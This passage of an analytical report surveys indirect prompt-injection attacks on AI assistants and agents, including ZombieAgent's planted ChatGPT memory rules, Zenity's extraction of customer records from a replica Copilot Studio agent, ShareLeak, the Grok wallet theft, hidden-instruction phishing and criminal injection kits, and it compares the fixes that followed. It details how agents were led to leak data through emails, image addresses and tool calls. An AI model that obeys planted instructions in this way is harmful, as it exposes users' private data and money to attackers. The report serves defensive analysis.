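ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, saves information for use in later chats. For a longer-lasting attack, the researchers put instructions in a file. After the user shared this file once, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory, to read an email from the attacker before every answer and to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The leak then continued with each message, including in new chats. Because the first rule pointed to an email, the attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another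 one.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this and tried to keep two risky functions, memory and connected services, apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service in a chat, it could not use its memory there, and it could not open an attacker's web addresses from memory. But it could still read its memory first and the mailbox afterwards.

A planted memory can do harm even if no data can leave. In another test, the researchers changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading health advice. Zenity had demonstrated planted memories in ChatGPT some months earlier, one of which, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, led it to recommend a malicious software component to a user who had asked for coding help. The same post describes a planted message that made Google's Gemini give the attacker's bank details to a user who had asked for a supplier's. An accounts department that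 paid an invoice using those details would lose money even though no data had left.

Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox and passed them to the researchers' server, which could then send the same planted email to each address. Radware (2026) calls this "worm-like", after programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The term slightly overstates the similarity, because the attacker's server sent the new emails and each recipient would also have needed to have their email connected to ChatGPT. Radware's announcement calls ZombieAgent zero-click throughout, although the version with lasting memory required the user to share a file.

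SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms that OpenAI released a fix on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the attack was reported. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, had reproduced the attack by 30 September. Radware doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the fix closed the route by which data could leave or only blocked the latest way of using it.

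ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent were live demonstrations. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an AI-generated database entry, states that data theft "had already occurred" before the fix. Radware's report describes only its own tests, and the OECD claim probably comes from misreading those tests as real thefts.

Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, and monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Removing hidden text is easy, but an attacker can still put instructions in a visible footer or at the end of a long thread, where few people look. Monitoring could catch more, but Radware sells a product for it and gives no detection rates.

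### Zenity's copy of a McKinsey agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025), the first of two articles on the subject, clients sent requests to a shared inbox, and the agent looked up their earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the request with the relevant background.

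Zenity's researchers attacked a simplified copy they had built of McKinsey's system, not the system itself. The copy had a file showing which employee looked after which customer, and tools for fetching Salesforce records and sending email. Any message to its inbox started it. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that the records came from a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer's data leaked.

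The researchers first emailed the agent to find out what it could use, and it replied with the names of its information sources and then a list of its tools. They used these names in further emails, and the agent sent them the entire customer file and dozens of complete customer records. Nobody at the fictional company had to do anything, whereas EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, though zero-click, had needed a user to ask a question.

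The agent sent only as many records as fit into one email, although Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the second article, describes this as the theft of a company's entire customer database. Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, leaking a database of 50,000 customers would take 500 emails, so limiting how many emails the agent sends could greatly reduce the loss.

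The test is weak evidence about McKinsey's own agent, which Zenity knew from a promotional video that may have left out filters or approval steps. Zenity's claim that McKinsey let any email start the agent seems to rest on the same video. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, which reproduces a case record from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, correctly classifies the attack as an exercise against an agent that Zenity built.

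The evidence about Microsoft's platform is stronger than the evidence about McKinsey's agent. The copy of the agent ran on the real Copilot Studio, with the protections Microsoft provided at the time, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour three weeks after Zenity's report. The case therefore revealed a weakness in a live platform, although it tested only a replica of McKinsey's agent.

### What Microsoft's fix covered

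Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a classifier that now recognised the emails used in the attack. *Pwn the Enterprise* says only that the "injection we used no longer works".

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The writer distrusts security firms' reports, which often exaggerate, but took this one seriously because Microsoft had. The article adds that administrators would struggle to find an attack afterwards. Microsoft logs what agents do, but a company would have to pick out, from a great many legitimate messages, the one that sent customer data to a stranger.

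Microsoft's fix did not change the agent's design, so a stranger could still start it, and it could still read the customer records and email any address. Later research supports Zenity's warning that other wordings of the attack would work. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that Tenable built a travel-booking agent on the same platform, filled it with invented customer data, and used simple prompts to extract card details and alter financial records. Tenable's agent was also a replica, and Tenable had chosen what it could access.

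Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that anyone could reach over the internet, so an attacker would have had plenty to try. But there is no sign that Zenity attacked them, and it is unclear how many could read customer records or send email. The count is therefore not enough to support Mitchell's claim that all of them "remain wide open to similar prompt injections".

### Data that leaves by email

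Capsule Security's findings of April 2026 show why it is difficult to stop agents from leaking data by email. Claw Times, a news site that summarises other outlets' reports, describes two attacks. In Copilot Studio, a planted entry in a SharePoint form made an agent look up customer data and email it to an outsider through Outlook. Capsule called this flaw ShareLeak. In Salesforce's Agentforce, a planted sales enquiry had the same effect.

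If this account is right, the Salesforce attack got past Trusted URLs because that control checks web addresses, and the data went out as ordinary email. Microsoft's safeguards had a similar gap. Software meant to block leaks of confidential data didn't react because the agent was using an approved Outlook function. Another safeguard flagged the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway.

According to Claw Times, Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 and lists it as not exploited. It also records that the attack required no user action, which fits an agent that starts when a form arrives. Claw Times claims the patch failed to stop the data theft but describes no successful attack after the patch. The data that left despite a warning seems to have leaked during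 Capsule's original tests.

Salesforce responded by making its agents ask a person to confirm email actions by default. This protects better than another filter if the person sees the full message and the recipient's address. But the agent no longer runs unattended, and a person who approves hundreds of routine emails a day may stop reading them.

### Limiting who can write and who gets an answer

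Zenity advises companies to list the exact email addresses that are allowed to trigger an agent. This suits an agent that processes invoices from a few known suppliers, but a public support inbox has to accept mail from strangers. The list also works only if the system can verify who sent each message. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that some support agents in De Ceukelaire's bug-bounty tests did not reliably verify who had written to them, a weakness like the missing ownership check at Meta.

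Restricting where the agent could send mail would have worked better in Zenity's test. The agent's job was to write to colleagues, so the mail system could have blocked its messages to addresses outside the company. The researchers would then not have received the customer records or the list of tools, however thoroughly they misled the model. A stranger could still have made the agent send requests to the wrong employee or put false information in an internal email, but those are smaller problems than the loss of a customer database.

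An agent that answers customers can't follow this rule. Allowing it to reply only to the person who wrote doesn't help, because in Zenity's attack that person was the attacker. Such an agent needs a limit on what it can look up. An ordinary program could verify the sender first and then give the model only that customer's records, so the model couldn't send anyone else's data even if it followed a planted instruction to fetch it.

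### Recruiting emails that obeyed a LinkedIn profile

In 2025 a LinkedIn user named Mattis added a line to his profile asking AI systems to include a flan recipe in their messages. He later received a recruiter's email containing one. Daily Dot describes this as indirect injection, in which the recruiter's software read the profile, treated the line as an instruction and followed it when writing the email.

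Tom's Hardware reports a similar case from May 2026. The user tmuxvim put text in a LinkedIn profile telling AI systems to write in Old English and address the user as "My Lord". A recruiter then sent tmuxvim a message in Old English that used "My Lord".

Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, these cases involved software that belonged to strangers, who were using it for real business and had not agreed to a test. The planted text was crude and in full view, so at least some systems in everyday use had little protection against it. The only harm was perhaps some embarrassment for the recruiters.

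The evidence is thin. Midwest Frontier AI notes that the flan email is known from a screenshot that Mattis posted, which suggests that an AI system probably drafted the message. It also considers that recruiters may use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for this work. If so, a recruiter, rather than an automated system, may have pasted in the profile and sent the draft without reading it.

Both profile owners could influence a message addressed to themselves, but it is unclear what else the recruiters' software could reach. Software that sees only public profiles has little to leak, but if it also holds other candidates' CVs or salary expectations, it could include those in a message as it did the recipe. There seems to be no public case of this.

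## What is known of use by criminals

The recruiters whose software followed instructions in a LinkedIn profile lost nothing, and most other known cases are researchers' demonstrations. Apart from the Instagram takeovers, the clearest case of criminal use is a theft in May 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chat assistant on X. Criminals are also trying out planted instructions in emails and web pages, but it is unclear whether any of these attempts worked.

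### The theft from Grok's wallet

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people in public posts. The cryptocurrency platform Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account, and Grok could use the wallet through Bankr's agent, Bankrbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions. A coded message then led Grok to authorise a transfer of about $150,000 in tokens.

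Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it. Bankrbot apparently treated a post from that account as an order from the owner, although any stranger could influence what Grok posted. Asking the owner to confirm large payments would not have helped much, because no person was acting as the owner.

The Bankr incident was more than a demonstration, because an attacker moved real money. It is less clear who bore the loss. Bankr says it recovered about 80 percent of the funds and that the rest is in dispute.

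On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, and promised to reimburse all losses. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, partly through prompt injection, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. If that is right, the weakness was still open two weeks after the first theft. But this is an outsider's opinion, and Bankr was still investigating the cause. Yu Xian also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though the amount stolen may be different.

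### Phishing emails written for two readers

The best evidence of attacks on email assistants comes from Barracuda, a company that sells email security. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda analysed a real phishing campaign in October. The sample email looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the mailbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent and direct them back to it.

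This campaign resembles the 2025 demonstration on Gemini, except that the emails went to real targets. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or name any victims. It is also unclear whether the hidden text ever changed a summary. Even if a recipient opened the attachment, the ordinary part of the email alone might have persuaded them.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the assistant's summary could have sent the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda presents this as a real-world example, but there is no report that anyone paid.

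Attackers have planted instructions on web pages too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes, among other attempts on the public web, a scam page with text intended to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. Such pages are good evidence of what their creators wanted, but they don't show that an agent followed the instructions.

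Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, for known patterns of indirect injection. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Most came from individual site owners who "seemed to be running experiments or pranks", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. SecurityWeek reported that attempts were increasing but still unsophisticated.

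Google's search of an archive of public pages is useful evidence about assistants that browse the web, but much less useful for support and email assistants, because the archive doesn't contain private emails, sales enquiries or payment references.

### Injection tools for sale

*Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, described criminals who were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's researchers found the advertisements on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* repeated Proofpoint's findings in August.

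Proofpoint examined samples of what the tools produce. One email hid a request for financial data in white text on a white background, a method researchers had demonstrated long before. Antivirus programs did not flag a sample PDF because it contained no malicious code. However, the position of the instructions in the file made Proofpoint doubt that an assistant would follow them. The calendar invitation seems more promising for an attacker because it appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it, so an assistant asked about the day's meetings might read it.

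The researchers saw advertisements and samples but reported no attacks or victims involving these tools. It is unclear whether anyone has bought a subscription. An advertisement on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a product works, because cheated buyers can hardly complain to the authorities. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and acknowledges that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation.

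Proofpoint suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Thefts of Salesforce data in 2025 support this. While Zenity was showing how to extract customer records from a copy of a support agent, thieves were contacting employees and posing as personnel or IT staff. Mitchell described one such attack, on the software company Workday. Few injection cases may therefore be known partly because there have been few injection attacks.

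### Why silence is weak evidence

The Instagram and Grok cases became public because their results were visible, whereas quietly copying a mailbox leaves no such sign. Intruders posted on famous Instagram accounts, and the tokens stolen in the Grok case moved on a public ledger. Meta noticed the abuse only on the weekend of the most conspicuous posts, weeks after it had begun.

Theft through an assistant also looks like the assistant's normal work. When Copilot opens a file because of a planted email, the access log can look the same as when it opens one to answer a genuine question. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the text the model received and a record of what it did next.

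Companies often lack records detailed enough to investigate an incident. Cai, Kim and Liu explain in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) that developers may not foresee which function calls an investigator will need, and that companies may turn off complete logging because of its cost or to protect privacy. Keeping every prompt would also mean storing another copy of the private emails and customer records the assistant had read.

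Cai and colleagues describe a research assistant that produced a report with false information. The log showed which web pages the assistant had read, which helped an analyst rule out both those pages and an invention by the model. The remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the assistant's store of reference material. But the log didn't identify the document among what could be hundreds, and 1,518 places in the program's code could have let it in. Checking them by hand would take hours. The investigation started only because a user noticed a wrong answer, and a victim of data theft may get a good answer and notice nothing wrong.

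A company that discovers a theft need not explain publicly how it happened. Coverager's *Indico Data discloses security incident* reports that Indico Data, which automates work for insurers, found in May 2026 that an intruder might have accessed names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The report lists the data and the protective measures but doesn't explain how the intruder got in. Nothing suggests prompt injection here, but a company could announce an injection attack in the same way. Meta's letter to Nebraska was unusually informative because it described the failed check.

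The absence of public reports is fair evidence against widespread exploitation of an assistant, but a few dozen careful thefts could easily have gone unreported. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack independently has a one-in-50 chance of being noticed, traced to injection and made public. The probability that none becomes public is then about 36 percent for 50 attacks (0.98⁵⁰) and far below one in a thousand for 500. The same limit applies to vendors' statements that they have seen no evidence of exploitation.

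### How incident databases overstate the harm

Incident databases can mistakenly count demonstrations as attacks. The best-known of these databases is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. By these definitions, a flaw that only researchers have used is normally a hazard.

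Language models apply the definitions to news reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini removes events that seem unrelated, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classifies the rest. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information, and each entry carries a notice that the entry does not represent its official views.

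In the OECD's entry on ShadowLeak, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), the model classed the flaw as an incident "even though no exploitation was confirmed", because it could have led to harm, which is the definition of a hazard. The OECD's entry on CoSnitch, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), treats the researchers' demonstration as a sign of "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". It also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as affected, which Microsoft's record does not.

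Majority voting doesn't correct such errors. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) concerns a flaw in Google's assistant for companies, which the security firm Noma found and Google fixed. The model labelled nine of the 11 listed news articles as describing an incident and two as describing a hazard. Its note on one of the hazard labels gives the reason that Google had fixed the flaw before any harm occurred. The entry took the majority label, incident, although at least one of the nine incident notes contained only the claim that harm "has occurred or was possible". All 11 articles covered the same disclosure, so their number adds little evidence about whether anyone lost data.

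Entries can also merge separate events. OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026) combines a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI had patched with flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run themselves. The summary links real financial losses to OpenClaw, but the title attributes "real-world harm" to both products. The explanation of the label begins with a third product, Langflow.

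OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) correctly labels the Grok theft an "incident" as well. A count of incidents in the database therefore combines real thefts with flaws that researchers reported and vendors fixed. The database is still useful for finding cases if the reader then checks the original reports.

People make similar mistakes without a model's help. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists PromptArmor's demonstration on Slack AI as an incident alongside a 2025 espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent. The campaign was real, but the hackers operated the agent themselves and lied to it about who they were, rather than planting text to turn another company's assistant against its users.

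Some lists of incidents also give wrong dates. Akto, a security vendor, dates ForcedLeak to March 2025, four months before Noma reported it to Salesforce. *Real-World Incidents*, a chapter of an online guide to AI security, dates EchoLeak to June 2023, about a year and a half before Aim Labs reported it. Readers who rely on these lists could conclude that the flaws had been public for much longer than they were.

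### A British insurer without a name

*Insurance Chatbot Exposed 80,000 Customer Records*, published by AI Security Wire in May 2026, describes an attacker who spent about three weeks taking policy documents, claims histories and some bank details through a British insurer's support chatbot. This would be among the most serious exploited cases if the report were true. The website labels the incident "confirmed" and claims that the insurer notified some 80,000 customers, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the financial regulator (FCA).

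The report does not name the insurer or an author, and neither regulator nor the press seems to have confirmed the breach. This is surprising, because some of the 80,000 notified customers would probably have complained in public. It is also surprising that the insurer's monitoring supposedly noticed nothing until the third week, since taking 80,000 customers' records in three weeks means taking one customer's records about every 23 seconds, day and night. A program could work that fast, so the pace doesn't disprove the account, which may be a disguised version of a real breach or an example invented for teaching.

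Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of prompt injection. The attacker reportedly asked for other people's policies by number, and the insurer's system returned them. As with Instagram, the requests were plain, and the system lacked an ordinary ownership check outside the model. The report shouldn't count as an exploited case until someone identifies the company or a regulator confirms the breach.

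### Chatbot leaks with other causes

A reported "chatbot leak" often doesn't involve planted instructions. In October 2026, *Millions of AI files exposed in leak* (Garlick, 2026) reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to various AI services, had left 17.6 million files in unsecured cloud storage. The files included personal details and logs from companies' chatbots. They were publicly accessible, so nobody had to deceive a model to get them. Limiting an assistant's tools would not have protected these conversations, because the leak began after the chatbots had finished responding.

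An assistant can also expose data without an attacker. Tangermann mentions a report that one of Meta's in-house agents caused a serious security incident in March 2026 by making sensitive user data available to unauthorised people, apparently without instructions from an outsider. The agent is easy to confuse with Meta's support assistant, which the company made more widely available the same month.

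## Which deployments are most exposed

The same few weaknesses recur across the documented cases. The table compares 19 of these cases. The missing check is the ordinary control that would have done most to prevent the harm, and choosing it is partly a matter of judgement. Repair times run from the finder's report to the vendor's fix, except for Meta and Lenovo, where they run from discovery. "At most" means that the vendor fixed the flaw on or before a known date.

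| Case | Who could write the text | What the assistant could reach | How data or actions got out | What the victim had to do | Missing check | Evidence | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Anyone, in the chat | Password resets | Reset sent to the attacker | Nothing | Whether the address was the owner's | Exploited | 0 |
| Grok and Bankr | Anyone on X | A cryptocurrency wallet | Transfer of tokens | Nothing | Whether the owner gave the order | Exploited | Unknown |
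| ForcedLeak | Anyone, in a sales form | Sales leads | Image address | Ask about the lead | Who controlled an approved domain | Live | 42 |
| SalesBleed | Anyone, in a sales form | Leads and accounts | Image address, Slack preview | Ask about the lead | Correct reading of web addresses | Live | 78 for addresses, 112 for everything |
| Einstein | Anyone, in a support request | Customers' contact details | Changed records | Ask a follow-up question | Confirmation of changes | Live | Unknown |
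| ShareLeak | Anyone, in a form | Customer data | Email | Nothing | Limit on recipients | Live | 52 |
| EchoLeak | Anyone, by email | Mail, files and chats | Image address, through Teams | Ask a related question | What a trusted service forwards | Live | About 120 |
| Reprompt | Author of a link | Chats and personal details | Web pages Copilot fetched | Click the link | Confirmation of the question | Live | At most 165 |
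| SearchLeak | Author of a link | Company mail and files | Image address, through Bing | Click the link | Confirmation of the question | Live | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | Author of a link | Chats, memory, connected accounts | Web pages Copilot fetched | Click the link | Confirmation of the question | Live | 230–260 |
| Lenovo's Lena | Anyone, in the chat | Nothing private | Code in a saved answer | Open the chat (support agent) | Encoding of answers | Live | At most 27 |
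| Eurostar | Anyone, in the chat | Help pages | Code in the tester's own browser | No victim shown | Encoding of answers | Live | At most 194 |
| Positive Security's bank | Author of an invoice | The customer's banking session | Code in the answer | Upload the invoice | Encoding of answers | Live | 2 |
| bunq's Finn | Anyone who sent money | Account data | False request on screen | Ask about transactions, then believe the answer | Limit on what answers may request | Live | Unknown |
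| Slack AI (2024) | A colleague | Private channels | Link | Ask a question, then click | Limit on outside links | Live | 6 |
| Saturday and DevBot | Any employee | Other employees' data, company tools | Answers and posts in Slack | Nothing, in most tests | The requester's own permissions | Live | Unknown |
| ShadowLeak | Anyone, by email | A mailbox | Web address opened by ChatGPT | Ask for a report on the mail | Limit on addresses after reading mail | Live | About 50 |
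| ZombieAgent | Anyone, by email or file | Mail, drives and memory | Web address opened by ChatGPT | Ask about mail, or share the file | Limit on addresses strangers supply | Live | 81 |
| Copy of McKinsey's agent | Anyone, by email | Customer records | Email | Nothing | Limit on recipients | Replica | 62 |

### Strangers' text, private data and an automatic way out

Ten of the 19 cases combine text from a stranger, private data and a way for the data to leave automatically. In seven of these, the victim clicked nothing. In the other three, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the victim had to open a link, but the data then left without further action by the victim.

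Cases that lack one of the three conditions support the pattern. Eurostar's chatbot had no private data, and the researcher who steered it found little worth taking. In the 2024 Slack AI demonstration, the secret key stayed inside the company until the victim clicked a link.

Agents that start work when a message arrives are the most exposed in this group, because attacks such as ShareLeak don't need an employee to ask the right question.

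The pattern is less useful for predicting which products will fail, because nearly every useful email assistant reads strangers' text and private mail, and most have some way to send data out. Products with this combination have leaked data in tests, but the cases are not enough to estimate what share of such products would.

### Power to act without an independent check

In the two cases that involved real attacks, Meta's and Grok's, the assistant could change an account or move money. All the data thefts in the table are demonstrations. One likely reason for the difference is that the attackers could immediately sell the usernames and tokens they got, whereas a stolen mailbox takes work to exploit. But two cases are very few, and the difference may partly reflect underreporting, since quiet data thefts are less likely to become public.

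The attack used in the Instagram takeovers failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it is good evidence for requiring an identity check that the assistant can't influence.

An identity check would not have helped in the Einstein case, because the employee was properly logged in and a stranger's text caused the change. Before an assistant changes anything important, the surrounding program has to establish both who the user is and whether that user actually requested the change.

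### Answers displayed as code

Lenovo, Eurostar and the bank described by Positive Security all let a model's answer run as code in a browser. The mistake was serious at Lenovo, where support agents opened the answers, and apparently harmless at Eurostar.

This is the easiest weakness to fix. The bank fixed it in two days and Lenovo in less than four weeks. Eurostar may have taken much longer, but it had misplaced the report of the weakness.

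Several of the data thefts relied on a milder version of the same fault. In ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser loaded an image because the answer contained one. Showing answers as plain text from the start would have prevented this, though SalesBleed would still have worked through Slack's link previews. Plain text is less pleasant to read, but a support assistant rarely needs to show images from other websites.

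### One service account for everyone

There is less evidence on shared accounts, and it comes mainly from Beede's month of tests of Saturday and DevBot. Claude Tag also uses shared accounts, but Pluto's testers failed to reach a private channel from outside it, which suggests that per-channel limits can work.

Limiting each assistant to its user's permissions protects against colleagues' requests but not against planted text. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Slack AI demonstration, the assistant stayed within the permissions of the person asking, but private data still leaked.

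### Cases that fit badly

The assistant in the bunq demonstration only had to display a false message, which fits none of these four patterns. A company that checks its assistant against them could miss this danger.

Meta's case closely fits the account-change pattern, but it is a poor example of prompt injection because the attackers mostly just asked for the changes. It is still just as relevant to a company deciding what its support bot may do.

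On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar attack methods, together called ReLeak. It is unclear whether anyone has used them against real victims. The headline calls ReLeak a "campaign" by hackers, which suggests real attacks, but headlines have used such language for researchers' demonstrations before.

### One bot with growing powers

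Suppose a shop has a chatbot that reads only help pages written by its own staff. A visitor might get the bot to write nonsense or do coding work at the shop's expense. The harm is limited to that if the shop displays the conversation safely when an employee opens it, because the bot has no private data and outsiders cannot edit the help pages.

The shop then adds order lookup, which gives the bot access to names, addresses and purchases. The possible harm now depends on how the program limits lookups. If it adds the logged-in customer's number to every lookup, a manipulated bot can fetch only that customer's orders. If the model can choose any order number, a visitor can ask for all 40,000 customers' orders one after another, without any clever wording.

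Order records also contain text that other people wrote, such as a gift message or a courier's note, so someone outside the chat can influence an answer for the first time. If the chat window loads images, that person could steal the customer's order details, or the bot could show the customer a false request, as Finn did.

If an assistant can send email, an attacker can use it to leak data without the data appearing on anyone's screen, and to send phishing messages from the business's real address. If incoming mail starts the assistant automatically, the attacker doesn't need a customer or employee to be present.

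*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which an agent called OpenClaw answers support email for a small booking business. It rates likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high and multiplies the two. Data theft requires an attacker both to manipulate the model and to get the data out. The attacker will choose the easiest route for each task, so the likelihood of each task is that of its easiest route. The likelihood of the whole attack is the lower of the two, because both tasks have to succeed.

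With no special protection, customer data theft scored 9, the maximum. Cutting off network access for the commands the agent runs blocked one route for stealing data, but the score stayed at 9 because data could still leave through email and images in chat messages. Restricting who the agent could email and removing suspicious web addresses from replies reduced the score to 3. The likelihood of the model being manipulated stayed high throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails.

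These scores are expert judgements, not measured rates. Two of the authors also wrote the bunq test account for Blue41, which sells monitoring products. Here, though, they mainly recommend limits that a company can set without buying one.

Finally, the shop lets its bot change account details. An attacker can now redirect parcels or take over an account without first extracting any data. This can also undo an earlier safeguard. Suppose the shop had allowed the bot to email order details only to the address on file. If the bot can also change that address, an attacker can have it enter a new one and then request the details. The shop may miss this risk if it reviews each function separately.

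Write access also makes the model's own mistakes more harmful. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that corrupts customers' bookings, with no attacker involved, because it leaves out the part of a database command that limits an update to certain records. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduced the score for this scenario from 6 to 3.

### Which repairs lasted

Some vendors trained a filter or model to recognise the attack researchers had reported, as Microsoft apparently did after Zenity attacked the copy of McKinsey's agent. An attacker may get around such a fix by rewording the text.

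A second approach, the most common in the table, is to close the route by which data left. Salesforce did this after ForcedLeak, Microsoft after EchoLeak and OpenAI after ShadowLeak.

Closing a route stops every injection that depends on it, regardless of wording, but researchers have often found another. SalesBleed followed the ForcedLeak repair, SearchLeak followed EchoLeak, and Radware reported ZombieAgent 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved.

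The remaining fixes limited what the model could do. Meta turned off its recovery tool. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe a change that requires a person's confirmation before an agent updates customers' contact details, an ability Zenity had exploited in Einstein. Salesforce also requires confirmation for some emails and Slack posts. Encoding a chatbot's answers is a similar fix because it prevents them from running as code.

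In none of the cases in the table did an attacker get past a repair of this kind. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there are few such repairs and most are recent. Vendors probably prefer to close attack routes because users hardly notice, whereas removing a capability takes away part of what customers bought.

### The case for relying on the model

These repairs would matter less if models reliably ignored planted instructions, and by some measures models have become much better at this. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that less than 1 percent of attacks reused from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

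The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a user was booking a tutoring session, and the planted text had to make the model record health readings instead. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models did so in one each.

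The choice of model makes a very large difference. Most real attackers won't try 320 versions of an email. Against the weaker Gemini attackers in the study, Argon resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios.

Other test conditions also made the attacks easier. Google switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and the planted requests were harmless, so the models' training to refuse harmful acts did not protect them. The models might have refused more often if asked to send out a customer database.

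Clear instructions also help. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test in which assistants received emails that mixed an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, neither model sent any. The rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65 to 12 percent. The test shows that models can follow a clear limit, but it included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether they would do so during one.

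### The case against

An assistant that resists attacks in a company's tests today may not resist later ones, because attackers will soon have better models. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced weaker attackers with Argon, Argon's own resistance over 150 tries fell from 100 to 87 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from about 73 to 34 percent, depending on which attacker Argon replaced. The team concludes that injection is "quite far from solved" and advises against relying on hardened models alone. Google had sounded more confident after Zenity's 2025 demonstrations, when a spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that its new layered defences "fix this type of issue".

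Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last figure would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, so some scenarios seem much harder to break than others. Still, a 63 percent success rate is far too high for an assistant that can reset passwords.

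Filters can also fail when attacks adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks adapted to each one. One classifier blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28 percent of the adaptive attacks.

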